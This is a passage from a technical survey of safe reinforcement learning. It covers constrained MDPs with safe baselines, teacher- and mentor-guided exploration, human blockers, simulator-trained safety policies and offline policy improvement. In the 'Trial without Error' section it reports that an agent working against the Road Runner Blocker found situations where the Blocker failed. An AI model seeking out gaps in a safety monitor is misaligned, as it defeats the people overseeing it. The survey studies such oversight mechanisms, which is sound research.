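which stays within 10 only if *q* is at most 4/14, or about 29 per cent. In general, the largest safe probability is

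*q* = (limit − baseline cost) / (worst cost − baseline cost)

*q* falls to about 1 per cent when the baseline cost is 9.9. When it is 10, there is no slack, so *q* is zero and the agent can never try the untested policy.

Stradi and colleagues build their algorithm, S-OPS, on this rule. Each time the agent runs the untested policy, it gets data that lowers its estimate of the policy's worst cost. When that estimate is 12, the agent can use the policy two times in three. When it is 10 or less, the agent no longer needs the baseline.

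Because zero violation limits only the average cost, the agent may spend about 29 of the first hundred episodes running a policy whose cost is twice the limit. That is reasonable for a cost like energy use. If the worst case were a disaster with a cost of a million, the rule would still allow the agent to run the untested policy about once in 250,000 episodes.

OptPess-LP and DOPE begin by running only the baseline while they estimate transitions, rewards and costs. To stay safe, they then raise every cost estimate by a margin for uncertainty, which is large for actions they have rarely seen. Once these pessimistic estimates leave room for other policies under the limit, the agent picks the most promising one. To encourage exploration, it makes its reward estimates optimistic by adding a bonus for actions it knows little about. DOPE is also optimistic about transitions, assuming the most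 favourable transition function that fits the data.

For both algorithms, the main term of the regret bound grows with √*T*/*d*, where *T* is the number of episodes and *d* is the slack, so halving the slack doubles that term. The bound on the length of DOPE's opening phase grows with 1/*d*², so halving the slack quadruples it. The slack is squared because the agent has to get its error below *d* before it can leave the baseline, and the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations.

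These opening phases can be very long. Bura and colleagues tested the algorithms on a simulated media stream, in which the agent chooses between a fast and a slow service at each of ten steps and must use the fast one no more than five times on average. The baseline used it once on average, so the slack was 4. With 21 states and two actions, the formula for DOPE's opening phase gives about 550,000 episodes, and the one for OptPess-LP gives about 46 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. These are upper bounds, but the ordering was the same in the experiment. DOPE moved on from the baseline and its regret began to level off, while OptPess-LP relied on the baseline for so long that its regret was still growing linearly. Neither broke the limit, but an algorithm without the pessimistic costs often did.

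In the same experiments, baselines with less slack led to slightly lower regret, which the bounds would not suggest. This is probably because Bura and colleagues used the best policy available at each level of caution as the baseline, so a less cautious baseline also collected more reward during the opening phase. A real baseline, though, may be both close to the limit and bad at the task.

A safe baseline doesn't always make learning slow. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies an agent that first explores without any reward and only later receives a task. With a safe baseline, its algorithms need as many episodes as the best algorithms without safety constraints, up to constant factors. Most of these results are for small problems in which the agent can keep a table of every state. *Provably Efficient RL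 under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends zero-violation results to larger problems with a linear structure, again starting from a safe policy.

### Can an agent make its own slack?

A baseline with little slack may not be the safest policy there is. If the baseline costs 9.9 and some unknown policy costs 2, the agent would do better to find that policy first and use it as its baseline. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, give an algorithm that does this, called MA-OPS. It looks for safe policies before it looks for rewarding ones, and mixes each candidate with the old baseline by the rule above. It stops when it has a policy with at least half the largest possible slack, which they write as *ρ*. It never breaks the limit along the way, and its regret grows with

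√*T*/*ρ* + 1/(*dρ*)

The original slack *d* now appears only in the second term, which is the penalty for starting from a poor baseline and doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with zero violation can do better, apart from constants and logarithms. For the second term, they compare two worlds that differ in which of two untried actions is safe. A policy that is safe in both worlds can give these actions only a small total probability, proportional to *d*/*ρ*, so the agent learns very slowly which world it is in. The time this takes grows without limit as *d* approaches zero.

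### What an agent gains by accepting violations

An agent with no safe baseline can still learn if its owner tolerates some violations. Researchers then try to bound the total violation, but they count it in different ways. In Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, episodes below the safety limit offset episodes above it. With a limit of 10 per episode, one episode at 18 followed by eight at 9 gives a total violation of zero. Stradi and colleagues object that avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash. They count only the excess over the limit, so the same nine episodes have a total violation of 8.

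Under this stricter count, Stradi and colleagues prove that an agent can keep its total violation below a constant, however long it runs, if a strictly safe policy exists, even if the agent doesn't know that policy. Their algorithm, CV-OPS, finds one by trial and error. One part of it chooses policies to reduce the violation, while another increases the weight on whichever constraint is violated most. When the average result is safe by a clear enough margin, the agent takes a random mixture of the policies it has used so far as its baseline and switches to S-OPS. All the violations happen in the first stage. Li and colleagues use a similar first stage for tasks with several objectives, and they note that a safe policy's existence doesn't protect an agent that has yet to find it.

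The table compares the main results. It gives only the part of the regret that grows with *T*, and it leaves out logarithms and the effects of episode length and the number of states and actions.

| Algorithm | What the agent must know about safe policies | Total violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP, DOPE | One strictly safe policy and its cost | 0 | √*T*/*d* |
| MA-OPS | One strictly safe policy and a limit on its cost | 0 | √*T*/*ρ* |
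| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of some strictly safe policy, but not the policy | Constant, if cheap episodes offset expensive ones | √*T*/*d* |
| CV-OPS | That a strictly safe policy exists | Constant, up to 1/*ρ*⁴ | √*T*/min(*ρ*, *ρ*²) |
| FlexDOME | The slack of some strictly safe policy, but not the policy | Nearly constant | *T*^(5/6) |
| SV-OPS | That a safe policy exists, even with no slack | √*T* | √*T* |

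A constant bound on total violation can still be large. In CV-OPS, halving the largest possible slack can multiply the bound by 16. A bound that grows with √*T* can be smaller for many episodes, but it keeps growing. If it were exactly √*T*, it would be 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, even though the average per episode would fall from 0.01 to 0.001.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) introduces FlexDOME, which aims below the real limit by a margin that starts wide and narrows as the agent learns. Unlike CV-OPS, it guarantees that the policy itself settles down, not just the average of many policies. Earlier methods with that guarantee had a bound on total violation that kept growing, at best with *T*^(6/7). FlexDOME's bound is nearly constant, but it learns more slowly than CV-OPS. Over a million episodes,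 the *T*^(5/6) term for FlexDOME is 100,000, while the √*T* term for CV-OPS is 1,000.

SV-OPS, also by Stradi and colleagues, is the clearest example of what an algorithm gains by allowing violations. Its regret bound doesn't depend on slack, and it works even when the safest policy only just meets the limit, where the mixing rule would forbid all exploration. Stradi and colleagues prove that avoiding this dependence on slack requires violations, since any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than √*T* must, in some environments, have regret that grows with √*T*/*ρ*. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) later showed, in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, that the average violation can shrink to zero without any slack, even when the constraints can change arbitrarily between episodes.

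Other recent work finds the same trade-off in different settings. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies the limit to each step, so a step below the limit can't make up for one above it. The agent knows only that a safe policy exists, and the aim is again a total violation that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the number of episodes an agent needs to find a good policy. If the final policy may break the limit slightly, the bound is no higher than for a task with no constraints. If it must stay within the limit, the bound rises by a factor of *H*²/*ζ*², where *H* is the number of steps per episode and *ζ* measures the available slack. With ten steps and a slack of 1, that factor is 100.

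### Impossible without what?

Bura and colleagues say that an agent must know a safe policy, because the constraint must always hold. Huang and colleagues make the narrower claim that zero violation is impossible for an agent that starts with no information. These claims are compatible, because an agent with a guarantee of zero violation must run some policy in its first episode, and that policy must be safe in every world that its designer considers possible. The agent therefore needs a safe baseline to start from, though it doesn't have to come from a teacher.

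General knowledge about the task sometimes provides a safe starting behaviour. In the earlier example with two policies that cost 0 and 20, suppose the limit is 12 instead of 8. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss has an expected cost of 10 in both worlds, so the agent has a safe baseline even though it doesn't know which policy is safe. Stradi and colleagues observe that many real systems have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. Other researchers assume that the agent knows from the start exactly which actions are dangerous. A designer may also be able to find a safe policy with a simulator or in logged data.

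*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) assumes that the dynamics, rewards and costs change gradually from state to state, at rates no greater than known constants. This smoothness lets the agent apply its experience to similar situations, but doesn't give it a safe starting point. SafeOpt, a well-known method for safe optimisation, therefore needs a starting set of safe choices as well as smoothness.

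The Heaven or Hell argument is conditional in the same way. It holds only while both worlds remain possible, and a mentor who knows which action leads to Heaven can rule one out with a single answer. If nobody knows and the agent has no safe option, the lowest chance of Hell that anyone can guarantee is 50%.

Accepting violations doesn't solve this problem, because the algorithms that start without a baseline rely on a fresh start after every episode. CV-OPS may break the limit many times before it finds a safe policy. A company tuning a wireless network could probably tolerate that, but someone with only one helicopter might lose it in the first stage.

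## How good and how available must the teacher be?

The teachers in the main experiments so far never crashed, and they answered every request immediately. A real teacher may occasionally crash, may never have seen the states the agent gets into, and may be too slow or too expensive to ask. How much of this an agent can tolerate depends on what it uses the teacher for.

### Teachers that crash

García and Fernández tested bad starting points in the helicopter task. They kept PI-SRL's exploration at σ = 0.009 but filled the agent's memory with cases from policies other than the usual clone of the safe teacher.

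| Starting policy | Average total reward per episode | Crashes before learning | Result of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | −13,940 | None | Slightly better still |
| Clone of the safe teacher | −85,130 | None | Near-optimal, few crashes |
| Poor | −91,724 | Occasional | Near-optimal, more crashes |
| Very poor | −108,548 | In nearly every episode | Some improvement, many crashes, then stuck |

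From the very poor start, learning ended in a *local minimum*, a policy that no small change improves even though a much better one exists. PI-SRL is prone to this because it only tries actions close to the stored ones. Its rule of learning only from episodes within 5 per cent of the best so far may also have stopped helping. From a near-optimal start, the cut-off is about −14,600, which excludes episodes that end in a crash. But if nearly every episode ends in a crash, the best one may be a crash too, and the rule would then let in similar crashes.

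The table also shows that average reward is a bad guide to safety. The clone and the poor policy differ by only about 8 per cent in reward, yet the clone never crashed. Someone who chose a teacher by average reward could easily choose one that crashes.

In 2019 García and Fernández used poor and very poor policies as teachers, so the agent got bad advice in unfamiliar states, where it most needed good advice. PI-SRL and PR-SRL (at *k* = 6) both still learned a near-optimal policy with the poor teacher, but did much worse with the very poor one. PR-SRL crashed far less often than PI-SRL, and less often than the teachers.

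An agent can be safer than its teacher because it learns only from its better episodes and so never stores many of the teacher's mistakes. This filtering takes time, and most of the crashes came early in learning, which is a serious problem for someone with only one helicopter. These bad teachers also acted partly at random, so the agent sometimes saw them do the right thing. A teacher that always made the same fatal mistake in the same state would probably be harder to improve on.

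### States the teacher never visits

Even a perfectly safe teacher may not cover every state the agent reaches. The agent that only copied García and Fernández's recordings of safe flight kept crashing, because its small errors took it to states the recordings didn't include. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed how fast such errors can compound.

Suppose a clone picks the wrong action with probability ε in any state the teacher would visit. In the worst case, one wrong action takes it to a state no demonstration covers, and every later action is wrong too. When ε*T* is small, the expected number of wrong actions in an episode of *T* steps is then roughly ε*T*²/2, so an episode twice as long has four times as many. If the clone recovered after each mistake, the expected number would be ε*T*.

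With ε at 1 in 10,000, a 6,000-step hover would contain about 1,500 wrong actions in the worst case, compared with 0.6 if the clone could recover. A 52-step episode in the company simulator would contain about 0.14 in the worst case.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works in rounds:

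1. The learner trains on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the program records the states it reaches.
3. The teacher gives the action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. The learner adds these answers to its data, trains again and returns to step 2.

The training data then come from the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. In early rounds the teacher can share the controls, as long as its average share over all rounds shrinks to zero. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) adds that the learner need not retrain on all the data each round. Any learning method whose average regret goes to zero works, including the gradient descent used to train large neural networks.

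Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a human as the teacher, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the teacher. DAgger did better than earlier methods in both games.

DAgger needs a teacher who is available throughout training, not just a set of recordings. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as judging whether it agrees with the learner's action in each state and, if not, giving the right one. The teacher therefore also has to know what to do in situations it would never have got into itself. For example, a careful pilot may have little idea how to save a helicopter that is tilting 25 degrees and sinking fast.

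DAgger also does little for safety during learning. The learner is in control during step 2, and corrections that arrive after the flight are too late to prevent a crash. That doesn't matter in a kart-racing game, but on a real machine the teacher has to act immediately, as it does in PI-SRL.

### The price of a person's attention

PI-SRL makes more than three million requests for advice in the helicopter task. A person who answered each one in a tenth of a second would need over 90 hours, and nobody can set four helicopter controls that fast.

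A person could instead watch the agent and step in only to prevent a disaster. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this in *Trial without Error* (2017) on three Atari games, slowed down so that a human could keep up. For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the human's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

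The researchers themselves chose what counted as a catastrophe: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the ways to die are more varied, it cut the death rate from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. At that rate, an agent that trained for 100 million frames would still die 10,000 times. An agent working against the Road Runner Blocker also found situations in which the Blocker failed. The Pong Blocker remained effective even against an agent that had previously been rewarded for causing catastrophes.

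Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worth it. These agents caused fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agent gradually forgot how bad a catastrophe was and had to cause another to relearn it. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently.

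Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would take years of human time in other Atari games. The time needed is roughly the time per judgment multiplied by the number of situations the person has to judge, and it rises steeply when danger is rare. If a Blocker needs 1,000 examples of danger and danger comes up once in 10,000 frames, the person has to watch ten million frames, which takes about 278 hours at a tenth of a second each.

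*Look Before You Leap* (2021) reports that human oversight took about 3 hours in each of two simple simulated tasks and about 5 hours in a third, with each judgment taking about a tenth of a second. The researchers saved time by making danger more common. They sometimes started the agent next to the obstacle, and they hid the penalties so that it would not learn too soon to avoid the obstacle. Few people would want to do this with an expensive robot, even if someone were ready to stop it. The paper suggests using old logs of catastrophes, if any are available.

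Besides the cost, the environment has to be slow enough for a human to react, and slowing it down also slows the agent's learning. Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that the agent could avoid by changing course at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the games. But the mistake that loses a point in Pong may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost, and an overseer would have to understand the game well to spot it.

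### An advisor who is safe and sometimes right

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) studies worlds that contain *traps*, states from which the agent can never make up the reward it has lost. At each step the agent either acts or delegates the step to an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take the best action with probability greater than some ε.

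This advisor can be terrible at the task. If every action is safe, for example, an advisor that picks actions at random qualifies. The agent can still learn to act almost as well as the best possible policy, which is a stronger guarantee than most mentor theorems provide.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it. At regular intervals the agent draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it now seems, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor only takes safe actions. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor.

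Suppose three hypotheses remain and the agent wants to pull a lever. Under two of them the advisor sometimes pulls it, and under the third the advisor never does, so the agent delegates. If the advisor pulls the lever, the agent can rule out the third hypothesis, and from then on it can pull the lever itself in that state. ε matters because if the advisor pulls the lever only one time in a hundred, the agent may have to delegate about a hundred times before it sees this happen.

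If α = 1 − γ, the agent in effect plans about 1/α steps ahead. Kosoy's bound on average regret shrinks with α^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows with α^(−1/4). Planning 10,000 times further ahead cuts the bound on average regret to a tenth and needs only about ten times as many delegations. The bounds also grow with roughly the 3/2 power of the number of hypotheses, so 100 hypotheses multiply them by about 1,000. The theorem applies only when the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses are finite and the true world is one of the hypotheses.

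Kosoy reached these conditions by relaxing stricter ones. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier result needed an advisor whose most likely action was always the best one. In that setting, only the advisor could see the reward. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* later relaxed the conditions for cases where a disaster is already looming. Every moment of delay then carries some risk, so an advisor that never loses long-term value would have to know exactly how to avert the disaster. Kosoy instead requires the advisor to be reliable only once the danger has passed, and allows its actions to carry a small risk until then.

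Kosoy's example works like a keypad. Confirming the right code of *n* binary digits averts a disaster, while confirming a wrong code causes it. Every keystroke also carries a small risk of disaster, about 1/*n*⁵. The advisor types and deletes digits at random, but it can tell whether a code is right once the full code has been entered. With *n* = 30, the advisor would need on the order of a billion keystrokes, each with a risk of about 1 in 24 million, so it would almost certainly fail. The agent has a short list of candidate codes, so it can enter one and let the advisor decide whether to confirm it. As the code gets longer, the agent's chance of disaster goes to zero and the advisor's goes to one.

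This is much easier for a teacher than demonstrating the task, because the advisor only has to recognise a good plan. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that under certain assumptions the method also prevents anyone, including the advisor, from tampering with the agent's reward or advice. It also says that the models still make many unrealistic simplifications.

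### A mentor who avoids dangers without recognising them

A mentor may find it harder to recognise danger than to avoid it. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a mentor may fail to see that a long, complicated sequence of actions ends in disaster, even though the mentor would never happen to carry it out. An overseer who only blocks actions that look dangerous would let such a sequence through.

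Cohen and Hutter's agent holds a collection of models of the world, each with a probability, and takes the most likely ones until together they cover a fraction β of its belief, say 95 per cent. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and works out how much reward the mentor would get under them. It lets the mentor choose the action if this reward exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero.

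The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor for help goes to zero. The safety theorem covers events that have never happened before. If the agent's models are rich enough to describe such an event, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it first, even if nobody has told it which events are bad.

The proof uses an imaginary world that matches the real one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Before the event, the two worlds produce the same observations, so the imaginary one stays in the agent's collection of models. If β is high enough, the agent takes it into account, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor.

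If *w* is the agent's initial probability for the imaginary world, the probability that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

(1 − β) / *w*

With *w* at one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a while, which would raise *w* by giving the agent much better evidence about the real world.

The theorem applies equally to useful and harmful novelties, so the agent avoids both. It can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one example the mentor flips a fair coin, and the agent earns 1 for heads and ½ for tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

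The mentor's own safety still matters, because the theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing the event. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because the agent is practical only with very simple sets of models. The theorem also doesn't give the number of questions the agent will ask before it can manage alone.

### Who decides when to ask?

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent, Mentee, is more likely to hand control to its mentor the more it expects to learn by doing so. It estimates how much its beliefs would change if it followed the mentor for one step, two steps and so on. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so there is only a finite amount to learn and handovers become rare. Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and in a small simulated world with a weak mentor it did better. But Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that its exploration is as safe as the mentor. When Mentee acts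 for itself, it may generalise badly and destroy itself.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses a distance between states instead, and needs no list of hypotheses about the world. Its guarantee only requires the agent to match the mentor, so an agent that crashes once in a hundred flights has no regret if the mentor crashes just as often.

| Method | What the mentor must be like | Performance the agent reaches | How often it asks | Where it applies |
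|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's delegative agent | Never enters a trap, and sometimes takes the best action | Close to the best policy | Number of questions grows with α^(−1/4) | Finitely many states and hypotheses |
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent | Does not cause the disaster itself | At least the mentor's, eventually | Probability goes to zero | Any world in its set of models |
| Cohen and colleagues' Mentee | Safe to explore with | At least the mentor's, eventually | Probability goes to zero | Any computable world |
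| *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* | As safe as the agent should be | Average shortfall against the mentor goes to zero | Share of steps goes to zero | Infinitely many states, with a suitable distance |

Average regret can take a very long time to approach zero. In *Safe Learning*, the bound on total regret over *T* steps grows with *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions of the state space. Ignoring constants, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after 10,000 steps in one dimension, but only after 10²⁶ steps in the helicopter's twelve. A real task may be far easier than this worst case, but the bound doesn't give an engineer a useful estimate of how long the mentor will have to stay.

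In all four methods, the agent decides when to ask for help using its own model of the world or its own measure of similarity. If the model or measure is wrong, the agent can be confident in exactly the states where it needs help, so it won't ask. Saunders and colleagues avoided this by leaving the decision to a person, who had to watch every frame. Cohen and colleagues think it is better to have the mentor block risky actions, wherever the mentor can be trusted to recognise them as they arise, because this interferes least with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

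## What can stand in for a missing teacher?

Every teacher described so far knew something about the task that the agent did not. Without a teacher, that knowledge has to come from somewhere else, because an agent that knows nothing can't guarantee that its first action is safe. The designer may have a simulator, old records, equations for the machine's motion or just an off switch, each of which can do part of a teacher's job.

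### Practising safety in a simulator

A designer can use a simulator to build a teacher rather than a finished policy for the real machine. A *safety policy* learns in simulation to recover from dangerous situations, then remains ready to intervene while a second policy learns the actual task.

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) tried this with a cart that balances a pole while moving to target positions, and with a small drone. They rely on physics working the same way everywhere, so that a drone that can level itself in one corner of a room can do so in another.

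During pretraining, the safety policy earns a reward whenever the machine is in a comfortable state, such as a nearly upright pole on an almost stationary cart. The simulator can start an episode in any state, so the policy also practises emergencies. Neural networks learn to estimate how many steps the policy would need to return to a comfortable state. Once the second policy starts to learn, the program checks this estimate at every step. For the cart, the safety policy takes over when the estimated recovery time exceeds 70 steps and hands back control when it falls below 30. To be cautious, the program averages only the worst 10 per cent of predicted outcomes.

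An estimate of recovery time can be misleading on its own. The true recovery time from a hopeless state is infinite, but a neural network's output changes gradually, so the network may give a moderate estimate for a hopeless state next to a recoverable one. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues therefore also estimate how close the machine will come to its limits on position and tilt. Their method works without a teacher but still needs a measure of distance to failure.

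The cart made at most 27 mistakes in any run of 500,000 steps, and the drone at most 7 in a million. Some runs had none. An ordinary learner made far more mistakes but reached about 98 per cent of the cart's targets, compared with 70 per cent for the safer method. The safety policy kept the cart away from the ends of the track, and some targets were near there.

Most of the variation in safety came from pretraining. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four safety policies for the cart and used each in three runs. One allowed no mistakes in any run, while the worst allowed more than 25. Every failure happened while the safety policy was in control, so the program had detected the danger but switched too late. In a typical failure, the networks' estimates of recovery time differed sharply just beforehand, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states. Switching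 at 30 steps instead of 70 eliminated the mistakes, but the cart then reached few of its targets.

Both phases used the same simulated physics, so the experiments show what happens when practice is too limited, but not what happens when the simulator is wrong.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, train their safety policy, called the guide, before the real task is known. The guide is penalised for unsafe behaviour and rewarded for exploring widely, so it learns to explore safely. Once the task is known, a new policy, called the student, learns it. The student earns a bonus for acting like the guide, and the bonus has more weight while the student is unsafe.

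A simpler plan would be to pretrain one agent in the simulator and keep training it on the real task. Yang and colleagues tried this with two standard algorithms in simulated navigation tasks. Pretraining did not make the agents safe, and they lost some of their safe behaviour as they adapted to the new reward. The best version of the guide method stayed within the cost limit throughout. The only other method that did so used an expert already trained on the target task.

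Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the simulator is also safe in the real task. The proof assumes that any given behaviour has the same expected cost in both, and that the real task's cost limit is no stricter than the simulator's. The hard part is building a simulator that meets these assumptions.

### When the simulator is wrong

Engineers often deal with simulator errors through *domain randomisation*. They train the policy in many versions of the simulator, each with slightly different physical properties, hoping it will also cope with the real machine. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) found that this was not enough for safety. Policies trained this way met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on a real remote-controlled car and a real four-legged robot.

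As and colleagues prove a bound on the difference:

real cost ≤ simulated cost + [γ*L* / (1 − γ)] × average mismatch

The mismatch is the distance between the next states that the simulator and reality produce. *L* measures how quickly expected future cost changes from one state to another. With γ at 0.99 and *L* at 1, the factor in brackets is 99, so an average mismatch of 0.01 per step could raise the total cost by about 1.

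Measuring the mismatch requires running the real machine, so SPiDR estimates it by comparing simulators. At each step of training, several versions of the simulator predict the next state, and SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost in proportion to how much the predictions vary. The policy learns to avoid situations where the predictions differ widely. SPiDR met the limit on both real machines, and the four-legged robot finished every trial without falling. The robot succeeded in only about 12 per cent of trials with a competing method at its default settings.

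The weak point is an error that all the simulators share. If every version leaves out the same effect, their predictions will agree and the penalty will be small where it should be large. Still, SPiDR was the only method to stay within the limit in one such test, a simulated car race with some effects that the training simulator lacked.

SPiDR does no learning on the real machine. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data and improves on it in the real environment. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total exceeds the limit, the cautious policy takes over. For example, with a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the agent can take an action whose estimate is 5 but not one whose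 estimate is 7.

The agent also trains in its own learned model of the world. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives the reward that policy would be expected to earn from there. The agent therefore benefits from avoiding a takeover only if it can earn more reward itself.

In one test, a real car had to reach a target behind three tyres without hitting them, using a cautious policy from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, the car ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward and never exceeded its cost limit. The safety proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe in the real environment, and García and Fernández require the same of a teacher.

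### Learning from old records

Factories, hospitals and call centres often have years of records but nobody who can write down the rule their staff followed. *Safe policy improvement* uses such records to compute a new policy that will probably do no worse than the old one, without any experiments. A well-known algorithm called SPIBB copies the old policy where the records are sparse. If an action appears fewer than, say, seven times in a given state, the new policy takes it exactly as often as the old one did. Among the other actions, it can choose whichever looks best.

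SPIBB needs to know the old policy. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate it from the records instead. If the operators turned left 30 times out of 40 in some state, the estimate is 75 per cent. They prove that the guarantee survives with an extra error of

[2*R* / (1 − γ)] × √[(3*SA* + 4 log(1/δ)) / (2*N*)]

where *R* is the largest possible reward, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, *N* is the number of recorded runs, and 2δ is the added chance that the guarantee fails. For 50 states, 4 actions, *R* = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, it would take about 49 million runs to bring this error down to 0.1.

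In practice the method needs far less data. Simão and colleagues tested it on a simple helicopter task, in which the agent flies towards a corner of a region without going too fast. The old policy scored 2.27 on average. Soft-SPIBB, a variant, limits the total departure from the old policy instead of copying that policy wherever data are scarce. The table shows how often each method beat the old policy, with its average score in brackets.

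| Method | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep reinforcement learning | 0.1% (−0.77) | 7.6% (0.25) |
| SPIBB, estimated old policy | 58.2% (2.29) | 97.3% (2.97) |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated old policy | 76.0% (2.48) | 99.6% (3.30) |
| Soft-SPIBB, true old policy | 99.0% (2.99) | 100% (3.54) |

In the estimated rows, a neural network imitates the old policy. Not knowing the old policy mattered little with 10,000 steps but a good deal with 3,000. These algorithms also need a distance between states. In the helicopter task, they use Euclidean distance to count nearby states as partial repeats.

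"Safe" here means only "probably not much worse than before", so the new policy may be as dangerous as the old one. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore adds a *shield*, which removes actions that are too dangerous. The method uses the records to estimate a range for each transition's probability, then calculates the chance of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst value in each range.

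Suppose an action led to a fall in 5 of 100 recorded attempts. At 99.9 per cent confidence, their formula gives a margin of about 20 percentage points, so the true risk could be almost 25 per cent. After 10,000 attempts with the same rate of falls, the margin would be 2 points and the true risk could be up to 7 per cent. A shield that permits a risk of up to 20 per cent would therefore block the action after 100 attempts but allow it after 10,000.

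The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. On a frozen lake with holes, small data sets led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The method also needs someone to specify in advance which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The risk over a whole run can exceed the permitted level, because the shield evaluates each action without counting the risks the agent has already taken.

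Records contain little information about actions that nobody took. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025), a policy learned from logs never broke its safety constraint in simulation, but it hardly ever recommended anything new. This was true even when the logged policy did far worse than random choice.

One remedy is to collect new data in small, tested steps. In *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) run several different policies in each round, all of which have passed a statistical test on the existing data. The variety of these policies makes it easier to test a wider range of policies in the next round. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) likewise adopts a new policy only if it passes such a test, and uses the old policy wherever the learner abstains. In more than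 2,000 trials on synthetic data, the method kept the rate of false approvals at or below 5 per cent. Both methods need an acceptable policy to start from.

### Correcting one action at a time

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, use past data without trying to work out what policy produced it. They learn only how an action changes a measured quantity that must stay below a limit, such as the temperature in a data centre:

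next value ≈ present value + *g*(*s*) · *a*

Here *a* is the action and *g*(*s*) is a neural network's estimate of how strongly the action affects the quantity in state *s*. A *safety layer* uses this model to check each action the agent proposes. If the predicted value is over the limit, the layer makes the smallest change to the action that brings the value back within the limit.

Suppose the limit is 27 degrees, the temperature is 26.5, and each unit of the action adds half a degree. The agent proposes an action of 2, which would raise the temperature to 27.5. The layer reduces the action to 1, so the predicted temperature is exactly 27 degrees. It calculates the correction with a short formula, which takes almost no computing time.

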